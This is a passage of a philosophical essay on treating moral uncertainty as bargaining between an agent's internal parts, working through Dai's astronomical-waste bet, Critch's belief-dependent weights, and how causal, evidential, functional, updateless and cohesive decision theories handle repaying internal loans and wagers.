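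Agents who don't know that the second offer is coming may keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni. Thornley argues that this gives them no reason to change their preferences, because they don't know what they missed. He accepts that someone with more foresight, such as a designer, might improve a short-sighted agent's results by completing its preferences, provided that some offers are more likely than others.

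Wentworth replies that an agent thinking ahead may not know which offers it will get. Thornley answers that the agent can treat its choice as one between gambles. Suppose that John and David have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, after which they would have a chance q of being able to swap again for pepperoni. John's utility is 2 if they keep the mushroom, and his expected utility is 1 + 2q if they swap. When q is above 50%, both of them do better by swapping, provided that David doesn't veto the pepperoni later. When q is below 50%, John does better with the mushroom, and the pair can lack a preference between keeping it and swapping without making a mistake. A contract covering many evenings might still compensate John for swapping, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on there being enough other decisions to trade over.

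Another commenter argues that they should take the anchovy whatever the odds. They will end up either with pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or with anchovy, which isn't worse as far as their joint preferences go. Thornley shows that this way of comparing gambles leads in a circle. Suppose you have no preference between a career in music and one in accounting, even if the pay changes slightly. By the commenter's reasoning:

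- You should prefer music to a coin toss between worse-paid music and better-paid accounting.
- You should prefer that toss to ordinary accounting.
- You should prefer ordinary accounting to a toss between worse-paid accounting and better-paid music.
- You should prefer that second toss to music, which is where you started.

The commenter later suggests that someone watching an agent that follows the Caprice Rule couldn't tell it from one with complete preferences, because a utility maximiser could have made any single sequence of its choices. Thornley replies that the difference shows up across separate choices. The agent might reliably choose pepperoni over mushroom but choose arbitrarily whenever anchovy is one of the options. These claims are compatible because any one efficient policy fits some set of weights, as Critch's geometry shows, but an agent that later faces a new problem can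 choose a policy that fits different weights.

So Thornley seems right that avoiding waste doesn't force an agent to adopt lasting weights. But he admits that nothing in his account makes an agent resist adopting them, since filling a gap in the agent's preferences needn't lead to any choice it now disprefers.

Even parts that would gain from a contract may fail to agree on one. Another comment cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which implies that rational traders with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. This problem matters for departments of an organisation, which can keep secrets from each other, but not for the parts of a single donor.

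### Parts that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If they program the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 27 by their own probabilities, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

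No fixed weights could give Alice and Bob 27 each. If Alice's share of the total weight is below a third, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake. Between a third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but one of the owners still expects at most 20.

An efficient policy has to change the weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot then observed. Suppose two departments of a charity start with equal weights. The health department puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90%, and the animal department puts it at 10%. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Suppose they then put the chance of rain on the following day at 80% and 40%, but it stays dry. The health department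 had given dry weather a 20% chance and the animal department 60%, so the ratio falls to 3 to 1.

Before the departments know the weather, the weighted sum used to judge a policy has one term for rain and another for dry weather. In the rain term, each department's expected utility if it rains is multiplied by its original weight and by the probability it gives to rain. The charity can choose its response to rain without affecting what it does in dry weather, so it should maximise the rain term separately. The product of the original weight and the probability then acts as the department's new weight.

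*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes this as settling a bet. After five rainy days with the original forecasts, the ratio would be 59,049 to 1. A department that had assigned zero probability to something that then happened would lose all its weight. Both departments accept these terms at the start because each expects its own forecasts to do well.

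If the parties have the same beliefs, every weight is multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. The donor is in this situation because her parts all use her probabilities. If she is torn between forecasts of 90% and 10%, she can combine them into a single probability of 50%. Rain would then be a reason to trust the first forecast more, but not to care more about malaria.

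Critch considers another reading, in which the weights are like beliefs about a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which values are correct. He finds this a bit unnatural, and notes that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" this way. But he suggests it might resemble the experience of answering a moral question by observing the world.

The reading makes more sense for worldviews like Karnofsky's, which combine moral views with factual ones. If a worldview's factual claims keep turning out false, a funder has reason to lower her credence in the whole worldview, including its moral views. She should still check whether those moral views are plausible without the factual claims, because a group that predicts elections badly could be right about how much hens matter morally.

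### What is left to bargain about

If full trading always produces weights, bargaining may seem to matter only for setting them. Once the donor had her weights, she would maximise the weighted sum and could forget about the parts. A defender of expected choiceworthiness could add that she might as well have chosen a common scale to begin with.

But the donor can't choose her weights by efficiency alone. Critch observes that it is efficient to serve one party and ignore the other, though the neglected party would have no reason to agree. The weights come from the rest of the bargain, including the disagreement point. In the one-year swap, bargaining from the 60/40 split gives weights on which a unit of good for future generations counts as much as about 1.19 units for health. If the donor bargains from her standing order to bed nets, it counts as only half a unit. If she used this second set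 of weights for all her later choices, her old standing order would permanently cut the weight of future generations by more than half.

The weights also depend on when the departments bargain. If the charity's departments agree on equal weights before either has seen a forecast, while they still share their beliefs, the weights stay equal whatever the weather. If they make the same agreement after reading different forecasts, rain changes the ratio of their weights to 9 to 1. If they wait until it has rained, they can start with equal weights. Each agreement is efficient given the departments' beliefs when they make it.

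The date of an agreement between an agent's parts can matter even when they agree about the facts. Suppose one part values a result half as much for each year it has to wait, while another does not discount for delay at all. If they agree on equal weights now, the impatient part's projects three years from now will count an eighth as much as its projects today. If the parts bargain again then, those projects will count in full. A plan that combines the two parts' aims consistently must therefore depend on when it began. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general claim in its title, where "non-Markovian" means that the rewards depend on history as well as on the present situation.

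A bargain that covered everything would leave the agent with nothing more to trade, but she would have to choose a starting point and a date to find its weights. In practice, she will make several smaller bargains, each with its own weights. When the third year comes, she can keep the old weights, even though neither part's present preferences would lead to them, or she can set new ones and give up some of the gains that made the original plan worth adopting.

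## Deals struck before the facts are known

The donor's parts bet on the result of a study before it came out. Wei Dai's 2014 post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* is about a similar bet that nobody ever made. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. Dai asks whether he should stop caring about it because the part of him that cares would once have bet its influence and lost.

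### Tom, Eve and the moral parliament

People used to think that the universe might support unlimited computation. When Dai wrote, the best guess was that it would support only a finite amount, on the order of 10^120 operations, before life became impossible. He imagines two people at a time when the question was still open. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much less about later benefits than earlier ones. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10^120 operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3. (That number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high.)

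Tom and Eve bet on the size of the universe. If it is small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is large, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Eve expects to gain $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he is happy with the deal because a large universe has so much more potential value. Money that improves the chance of a good future there matters far more to him than money in a small universe.

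Dai then applies the bet to one person's moral parliament. While the size of the universe was in doubt, the delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have traded their votes in a small universe for extra votes in a large one. The universe now seems small, so delegates who care little about waste should control the parliament. Yet Dai found he still cared about it. He wrote that either he had no such parliament at the time or his delegates weren't smart enough to make the deal.

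This raises two questions. One is whether he should now act as if his delegates had made the bet. The other is whether they should make such bets from now on, since cosmology and the physics of computation are still uncertain.

In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Ngo (2019) asked for a fuller treatment of the parliamentary model, and a commenter pointed to the preprint by Cotton-Barratt and Greaves. Dai replied that the preprint didn't seem to address his puzzle, which he considered a central open problem for moral uncertainty in general. He added that a version of the puzzle also arises for maximising expected choiceworthiness.

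### The bet with smaller numbers

Suppose an agent has two parts, T and E, and gives them equal weight. The agent has one unit of resources to spend, and the universe is equally likely to be small or large. T values the whole unit at 1 if the universe is small and 1,000 if it is large. E values it at 1 either way. Without a deal, each part controls half the unit in both cases.

| | T's share if small | T's share if large | T's expected value | E's expected value |
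|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50% | 50% | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| Deal | 0% | 75% | 375 | 0.625 |

Under the deal, E takes everything in the small universe and keeps a quarter in the large one. This is very nearly the Nash bargaining solution, which would leave E with 24.975% in the large universe. Both parts gain, but if the universe turns out to be small, T gets nothing.

The Nash formula doesn't protect T from that outcome because it depends only on each part's expected value. Many people dislike a bargain that can leave one theory with nothing once the facts are known. Ngo doubts that such intuitions deserve much weight, since people also spread their donations over many charities even when one has the highest expected value.

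T would sell nearly all its influence in the small universe even if each extra bit of resources did less good than the last. For example, if both parts valued resources by the square root of the amount, T would keep about two millionths of the unit in the small universe and 67% in the large one.

The deal also fits a single set of weights, in which one point of E's value counts as much as 1,000 points of T's. In the small universe, the whole unit is worth 1,000 if E gets it and 1 if T does, so E should get everything. In the large universe, it is worth 1,000 whichever part gets it, so the weights allow any division, including the one in the deal. An agent with these weights would give E everything on learning that the universe is small, without thinking about debts or promises.

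The ratio of 1,000 to 1 doesn't mean the agent thinks E's concerns are more important, because dividing all of T's numbers by 1,000 would make the weights equal.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can produce the same result, so the agent can't avoid the puzzle just by averaging instead of bargaining. Suppose she puts the two theories on a common scale by making the gap between the best and worst prospects equal for both. If she does this before she knows the size of the universe, T's numbers shrink by a factor of about 500, because its best prospect scores 500.5 and E's scores 1. A unit in the small universe is then worth about 0.002 to T and 1 to E, so she gives it all to E. If she sets the scale after learning that the universe is small, the unit is worth 1 to each, and she has no reason to prefer E.

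### Whether to make such bets now

The parts don't need to start from even odds. Suppose they expect a survey to settle the size of the universe before they spend the money. The Nash formula gives these deals:

| Chance that the universe is large | E's share if small | E's share if large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0% |

If the chance of a large universe is 1%, the deal raises T's expected value from about 5.5 to 10 and E's from 0.5 to 0.99. An agent who is already 99% sure that the universe is small therefore still has a strong reason to let T trade away all the influence it would have in a small one. T makes this trade as long as the chance of a large universe is at least about 1 in 500.

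This bet may be hard to make in practice, because the evidence has to arrive while the agent still has money to spend. If she has to donate before anyone learns the size of the universe, she can't give different amounts in the two cases.

The calculation also needs T's values to be finite. Some commenters on Dai's post thought the universe was probably infinite. If T assigns infinite value to an infinite universe and gives that possibility any chance, T's expected value is infinite with or without the bet. Subtracting one infinite value from the other doesn't give a gain that the Nash formula can use. Another commenter replied that we could only affect a finite part of an infinite universe, because its accelerating expansion carries more and more galaxies out of reach. On that view, the parts should bet on the amount of resources people could reach rather than on the size of the whole universe.

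Not everyone who cares about the far future would want to bet. Someone might care about what fraction of the universe contains worthwhile lives, rather than how many there are, and so wouldn't consider a universe a thousand times larger to be a thousand times better. Dai estimated that over 80% of the delegates in his own parliament who care about astronomical waste would consider a vastly larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. A commenter who disagreed put the figure at 50% or 60%. The remaining delegates would have less reason to sell their votes, so some concern for the far future could survive even if the universe proved to be small.

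### Ways out of the puzzle

Tom and Eve's deal depends on whether the universe turns out to be small or large. In the small universe, Eve's delegates gain power and Tom's lose it. Both groups want this in advance, because Tom's delegates care more about having power in the large one. One commenter on the 2014 post thought that a parliament should make deals that depend on later discoveries instead of redistributing resources unconditionally, but the puzzle arises from deals of this kind.

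Another commenter suggested that the parliament might be a bad model of how people think or how they should think. Dai agreed that the puzzle made him more sceptical of the parliament, but pointed out that dropping it doesn't remove the underlying problem, because an agent who doesn't let her moral theories trade will probably miss some Pareto improvements.

Dai also considered that there may be no fact about how someone should act under moral uncertainty. He compared the question to asking how to make decisions if you can't understand basic decision theory. A commenter replied that even someone in that position has a sensible option, since they can follow the rules of thumb recommended by people who understand decision theory and are on their side.

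A third commenter preferred that the parliament choose a lifetime policy once, with branches for every way the agent's moral beliefs might change. This doesn't avoid the puzzle either, because the parts in the example are already bargaining over a whole policy, and that policy gives T nothing in the small universe. If the agent instead waits until she knows the answer, T keeps its half, but both parts lose the gains they expected from the bet.

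The result also depends on when the agent makes her one decision. Suppose two people have the same moral beliefs and evidence today, but the older one once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, while the younger one grew up knowing that it couldn't. If each follows the policy that looked best at the start of adulthood, the older person should care less about the far future than the younger one. Their different histories don't seem like a good reason for them to differ so much, especially if neither ever thought about making a bet.

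In the discussion that Ngo started, John Maxwell suggested giving every delegate the same discount rate, or having four kinds of delegate so that the parliament could treat selfishness and impatience as separate questions. That would block a trade that relies on Eve's impatience. But T and E don't discount the future, and they still want to bet. Maxwell acknowledged that similar problems might appear in another form.

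Another objection to the 2014 puzzle is that the agent might be unable to do what the deal requires if the universe is large. Someone who already works hard for the far future may not be able to do much more, and huge sacrifices might make them less productive for years. E would then have nothing to offer T, and T would have no reason to give up anything in the small universe.

This is a good reason to reject some bets, but in the example, a very small transfer from E is enough to make the trade worthwhile for T. If the agent could transfer only a thousandth of the unit from E to T in the large universe, T would gain 0.5 in expectation and lose only 0.25 by giving up its half of the small universe. So the objection holds only if the agent can do almost nothing more for T.

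The same commenter argued that an ordinary donor would shift her money when she learned the size of the universe, even without an imaginary deal. She would give more to work on the long-term future if the universe could support 3^^^3 operations than if it could support only 10^120, because that work would look more valuable relative to other causes.

This works only if the donor can compare the two value systems. Suppose she thinks that one point of E's value matters as much as 20 points of T's. Measured in T's points, the choice is then between 20 for E and 1 for T in the small universe, so she will fund E there, and between 20 and 1,000 in the large one, so she will fund T. But if she thinks that a point of E's value matters half as much as a point of T's, she will fund T in both. Under the imaginary deal she would give T nothing in the small universe, so in this case the deal leads to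 a different choice.

Dai returned to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepting that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject acting as if the deal had taken place. Dai also considered whether people in a small universe could affect larger ones, for instance if their universe is a simulation inside a richer one. If they could, T would have been wrong to value resources in the small universe so little, and might never have wanted the bet.

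### Contracts made with present evidence

Lloyd responded to Dai's puzzle in the comments on a post by Plant, agreeing that internal bargaining could leave an agent under the "dead hand" of her old evidence. Suppose outcome X looked unlikely, and two parts of the agent, A and B, agreed that she would do what A wants if X happened. She now learns that X has happened, and that it had looked unlikely only because her evidence was poor. She has much more credence in B's moral theory than in A's, so it seems strange that she should do what A wants.

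Lloyd therefore proposes that the agent follow only the contracts her parts would have made earlier with the evidence she has now. In the example, she learns that the universe is small and asks what T and E would have agreed to if they had known this from the start. T would have refused to give up half of the unit in return for a payment in a universe that doesn't exist, so T keeps its half and Dai can go on caring about astronomical waste.

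But this reasoning also cancels the other side of the bet. If the universe turns out to be large, E would never have agreed to give up a quarter of the unit for nothing, so E keeps its half too. An agent who follows the rule in both cases ends up with the no-deal values of 250.25 and 0.5.

The rule also cancels the donor's wager on pandemic research, because whichever part of her lost would keep its money. Yet the bet seems unobjectionable, since she made it only a few months in advance, with reasonable evidence, about something that affected how much good her money could do.

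In a wager between the parts, the losing part generally has to give up its stake after the agent learns the result. It would never have agreed to do so had it known the result beforehand, so the proposal cancels every pure wager as soon as the agent knows who lost. The parts could still make swaps, and loans whose benefits don't depend on anything uncertain.

It also creates a difficulty for loans that go wrong. Suppose the outbreak that led the donor's health part to borrow $4,000 from the future part turns out to be a false alarm after the money is spent. Given present evidence, the parts would never have agreed to the loan, so no contract requires the health part to repay it. The future part would lose its $4,000 unless Lloyd added a rule that a part must return what it took under a contract that is no longer binding.

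A narrower version might correct mistaken odds without cancelling the bets. If the donor learns that a 10% chance was really 40%, she could work out what her parts would have agreed to at 40% and then pay whichever part won. This makes sense for events that depend on chance, such as next year's weather, but it is harder to apply to the size of the universe, which was the same all along. The 50% in Dai's story reflected people's ignorance, so the only "correct" odds may be 0% or 100%. The pandemic study raises the same problem, because the method either worked before the study or it didn't.

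A better compromise would be to keep the bets that the agent decided to make and ignore those that her parts would merely have accepted. Dai never decided to bet on the size of the universe, so he could continue to care about astronomical waste. The donor did decide to bet on the study, so she would have some reason to stand by the result. This still wouldn't settle whether Dai should make new bets from now on.

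But Lloyd can't easily adopt this compromise. His contracts are all imaginary, so he has to choose some body of evidence for the imagined parts to use, and the agent's present evidence is the least arbitrary choice. With that choice, she gives up every gain from betting on the facts. If she thinks those gains matter, she needs a reason to honor a bet even when she knows that a part has lost it.

### Trades across people and worlds

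Larks, an Effective Altruism Forum user, extends Dai's idea to uncertainty about how influential a person will be. In this thought experiment, your moral theories bargain before they know your position in life. One is a deontological theory, which holds that the most important thing is not to break moral rules yourself. The other is an aggregative theory, such as utilitarianism, on which what matters is your total effect on the world.

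The deontological theory gives equal weight to guiding you whether you become a shop assistant or a president, while the aggregative theory gives much more weight to guiding a president. A trade between them might therefore have you follow moral rules if you turn out to be an ordinary person and maximise total welfare if you turn out to be an important leader. Larks suggests drawing the line at the 75th percentile of influence. The bottom 75% of people would account for 75% of what matters under the deontological theory, but only about 38% of total impact if impact has a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve).

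The 38% is right only for a particular spread. The share depends on the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of impact, which has to be about 0.98:

| Standard deviation | Impact at the 99th percentile, compared with the median | Share of total impact from the bottom 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | About 10 times | 38% |
| 2 | About 105 times | 9% |
| 3 | About 1,070 times | 1% |

The first row seems too equal if it is meant to cover both shop assistants and presidents. A wider spread makes the trade more attractive. Suppose you give the two theories equal credence, and that without a deal each would have half the influence over you in every position, and so get 50% of what it values. With Larks's figures, the deal raises this to 75% for the deontological theory and 62% for the aggregative theory. With a standard deviation of 2, the aggregative theory would get 91%.

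The line doesn't have to be at 75%, however. With equal weights, the Nash formula would put it at about the 69th percentile in the first row and the 84th in the second. As influence becomes more concentrated, control over fewer people is enough to achieve most of what matters under the aggregative theory.

Under the resulting arrangement, ordinary people would tell the truth while their leaders, in Larks's description, pay little attention to their own moral violations. Many deontologists would reject the assumption that makes this attractive, because a president has more opportunities than a shop assistant to lie, break promises and order people's deaths. If the number or seriousness of the rules you break matters in a theory, that theory also has more at stake when you are powerful, so the two theories would have less to gain from dividing up positions.

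Larks applies the same reasoning to theories that favour particular groups. A deal between a theory that favours Britain and one that favours Korea could make you a British nationalist if you are well placed to become a British MP, and a Korean nationalist if you have similar prospects in Korea. A theory that puts great weight on honest accounts would do best to concentrate its influence over you on the case where you become a company's chief financial officer. Such deals could encourage people to do their jobs well, but they could also give a theory influence over you simply because your job serves it.

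The theories could also trade across universes of different sizes before any physics is known. An aggregative theory might give up all its influence in finite universes in return for control of infinite ones. Whether it would have to give up all of it depends on its weight and on how likely an infinite universe seemed then. A theory that discounts events far away in space or time would have less reason to make this trade. According to Larks, someone who now believes that the universe is finite should then reduce either their credence in aggregative consequentialism or its influence.

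Only the second of these could follow from a trade. Finding out that the universe is small means, at most, that the utilitarian part has lost a bet. It doesn't make utilitarianism any less likely to be true.

This version of the bet also needs a stranger starting point than Dai's. Dai could recall a time when he thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but nobody has ever known every fact of logic and metaphysics while knowing no physics. It is therefore unclear what odds the theories should use. If an infinite universe seemed very likely from that starting point, the aggregative theory would have to give up much more in exchange than if an infinite universe seemed very unlikely.

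Larks notes that parties to a bet often pay auditors to determine who won, and suggests that moral theories might similarly agree to spend a lot on physics research. An agent's parts have the same beliefs, so they wouldn't disagree about the result. But someone who wants to spend less on future generations has a motive to conclude too quickly that the universe is small, and independent research could guard against that.

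## Whether the losing side has a reason to pay

Suppose the study finds that the new method of preventing pandemics doesn't work, so the donor's future part has lost its wager and owes the health part $4,000. Or suppose, in the case of the loan, that the outbreak is over and the health part owes the future part $5,000. In both cases, the donor would split her money 60/40 if she decided afresh, and the part that pays gets nothing further in return. Whether she has a reason to pay depends partly on which theory of rational choice is correct, and four such theories disagree about cases like hers.

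Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. The agent imagines performing each act, works out what it would cause, and holds everything else fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. Fusco (2023) gives formulas for the value of an act A on each theory:

- causal: Σ P_A(S) × V(AS)
- evidential: Σ P(S | A) × V(AS)

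Both formulas sum over the possible states of the world S, and V(AS) is the value of doing A in state S. P_A(S) is how likely S would be if the agent did A, while P(S | A) is how likely S is once we learn that she does A. The two probabilities differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory permits smoking, but the simplest version of evidential decision theory forbids it because smoking would be a sign that you have the lesion.

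*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, someone who predicts your decision by accurately modelling your reasoning computes the same function as you. When you imagine deciding differently, you should therefore imagine a different prediction too, but not a different lesion, because a lesion doesn't compute anything.

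Updateless decision theory goes back to a post by Wei Dai. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program that receives memories and sensory data and has to choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. U(E) is the value of a possible course of events E, and M(f, E) is how likely E is, before any input arrives, if the agent follows f. She finds the best policy and then does whatever it prescribes for the input she receives. Evidence tells her which line of the policy applies, but it never leads her to choose a new one. (Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses whole policies, so functional and updateless decision theory usually agree.)

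### The loan and Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers a lift to the city if the hitchhiker will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

A hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average, since she has a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying. One who promises to pay but wouldn't do it loses $990,000 on average. Yet once they reach the city, the hitchhiker should keep her money under causal decision theory, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. She should also keep it under evidential decision theory, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would only indicate that she is $1,000 poorer. If the driver can tell that she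 reasons in either of these ways, she will probably die in the desert.

Under functional decision theory, the hitchhiker should pay. The driver's judgement depended on what the hitchhiker's decision procedure would do in the city, so when she imagines refusing, she must also imagine that the driver probably left her behind. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay because paying is part of the best policy.

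The donor's loan has a similar structure, because the health part has already had its benefit in the world she still lives in. The donor as she was last year plays the driver's role, since she would have made the loan only if she expected to repay it. On the causal theory, the donor should default unless repaying leads to something good later. Defaulting saves the health part $5,000, and another loan on the same terms would be worth 1,000 units to it, so repaying is better for it only if more than five further loans are expected to depend on this repayment. On the evidential theory, a default is also bad news about her future behavior, even if today's choice doesn't affect it.

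The functional theory's advice depends on how she predicted last year that she would repay. If she reasoned through the choice as she is doing now, her prediction and her present decision come from the same function, and she should repay. If she instead looked up how often people keep their resolutions, she would have made the loan whatever she decides now, and repaying seems only to hurt the health part.

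Yudkowsky and Soares think paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind in the following case. You see two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because she predicted you would leave the $1,000 behind if you saw both boxes were full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. If that is why people pay the driver, the case gives less support to repaying an internal loan, which involves no rescuer to betray.

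### The wager and the counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about this until the coin had landed, and you will never meet Omega again.

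Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, you should refuse under causal decision theory, since your payment can't cause anything in a world where the coin came up heads. You should also refuse under evidential decision theory, because you have updated on the coin and the probability of heads is zero whether you pay or not. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that under both theories, you would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

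Functional decision theory recommends paying, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it. Their formula still includes the heads world after the agent sees tails, and Omega's prediction in that world depends on what her procedure does on seeing tails. Updateless decision theory also recommends paying, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory gives no clear answer, though he argued for paying if the game repeats.

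The donor's wager also pays off in a world that may not come about:

| | Method works | Method fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health part, no bet | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Health part, bet | 3,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| Future part, no bet | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Future part, bet | 21,000 | 0 | 10,500 |

Now that the method has failed, the future part has to give up 4,000 units. In exchange, it would have received an extra 9,000 units if the method had worked.

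The wager is harder to defend than the loan. Of 1,000 hitchhikers who would pay, about 990 survive, and each of them is better off than almost everyone who would refuse. Of 1,000 people who would pay Omega, about 500 get $10,000 and the other 500 lose $100. The payers are richer on average, but each of the unlucky 500 is poorer than someone who would have refused. A person who cares only about what actually happens to her can accept the argument for paying the driver and still refuse Omega.

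One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tries to persuade such a person with another case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 either way, and people who never pay get nothing. This is a good reason to care about what you would have done in the other world, but only because Omega rewards you in this one, whereas nobody rewards the donor's future part when the method fails.

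The donor's wager also has no Omega to connect the two worlds. If she considers only what to do when the method fails, paying only moves $4,000 from one part to the other. If she instead compares a policy of paying whether the method works or fails with a policy of never paying, she sees that both parts gain from the first policy. An updateless agent makes that comparison automatically because she chooses a whole policy.

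| | When the benefit comes | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Earlier, in this world | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Internal loan | Earlier, in this world | Pay only for the sake of later deals | Pay only if it is good news about later deals | Pay if last year's prediction used the same reasoning | Pay if the best starting policy included the loan |
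| Counterfactual mugging | In the other world | Refuse | Refuse, unless similar agents exist there | Pay | Pay |
| Internal wager | In the other world | Refuse | Refuse, unless similar agents won their bets | Pay if one rule governs both results | Pay if the best starting policy included the wager |

### When similar agents won their bets

An evidential decision theorist may still pay if the other circumstances are real somewhere. Suppose another donor, much like ours, bet on a different method that worked. The two donors reason alike, so if ours pays, that is evidence that the other pays too. Let r be the resulting increase in the probability that the other donor pays.

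Our donor's future part loses 4,000 units by paying, but its cause gains 9,000 × r from the other donor, so it comes out ahead if r is more than about 44%. The health part gains 4,000 units and loses 3,000 × r, so it comes out ahead whatever r is. With 1,000 donors who won such bets and 1,000 who lost, a correlation r of 0.1% between each pair would be enough for both parts to gain.

This reasoning requires parts that value good done by other people as much as good done by the donor herself. It suits a theory on which future generations matter wherever they live, but not an egoist who wants money in her own account. It also requires the other circumstances to exist. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all existing worlds. And if two donors bet on the size of the one universe they share, it can't be small for one of them and large for the other.

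Causal decision theory ignores such correlations. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will have to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many of them. She has infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and in charge of one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so on the causal theory this adviser should tell Eve to take piece 37. If all the advisers reason this way, Eve has to leave. An evidential adviser might refuse the piece because that would be a sign that the others refuse theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

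### Binding yourself in advance

The donor could avoid the problem by giving her $10,000 to a trustee before the study comes out. The trustee would be instructed to send $3,000 to health charities and $7,000 to the future part's charity if the method works, and everything to health charities if it fails. If she approves of the bet at that point, she should set up this arrangement under both causal and evidential decision theory. When the result arrives, the trustee pays and she has nothing left to decide.

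Arntzenius and colleagues think this is the right lesson. When Eve makes the decisions herself, one piece at a time, she also ends up taking every piece, unless she can commit herself to stopping after, say, the first million. They say that people who can't commit themselves in this way may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the idea that each of her choices could be rational while the whole sequence is irrational, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times. On this view, a donor who defaults has made no mistake, though she would have done better with a trustee.

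Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this is too weak a defence of the standard theories. Arntzenius and colleagues rely on what he calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham compares this with a defence of causal decision theory in a case where Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting there. Whichever city the man picks, the causal theory implies that the other would have been better. The defence is that he would have a 50% chance of surviving if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. But the coin would change the problem, and a good theory should also handle the case where he doesn't have one.

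Similarly, telling the donor that she should have hired a trustee doesn't help her if she couldn't have hired one. Meacham agrees that it would be unfair to blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid. But some theories do avoid it, including one that he constructs himself, cohesive decision theory. It gives each strategy CS the value

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ),

where a strategy specifies an act for every decision problem, ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. She adds up the values of the possible worlds wᵢ, weighted by how likely each one initially was on the supposition that she follows the strategy. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem she now has. This is very close to updateless decision theory, although Meacham doesn't treat decisions as the outputs of a function.

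An agent who follows this rule needs no trustee or prior plan. She does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never thought about it. Dai's question about the size of the universe requires such a rule because he never made the bet.

Cohesive decision theory can recommend a loan that the agent will not repay. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and each strategy is evaluated as if she were certain to follow it. By the same reasoning, a donor who always defaults should make the loan, since lending and repaying is better for both parts than no loan. When she defaults, her future part loses $4,000. Before lending, she needs a realistic forecast of whether she will repay, which the theory leaves out.

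### Objections to paying

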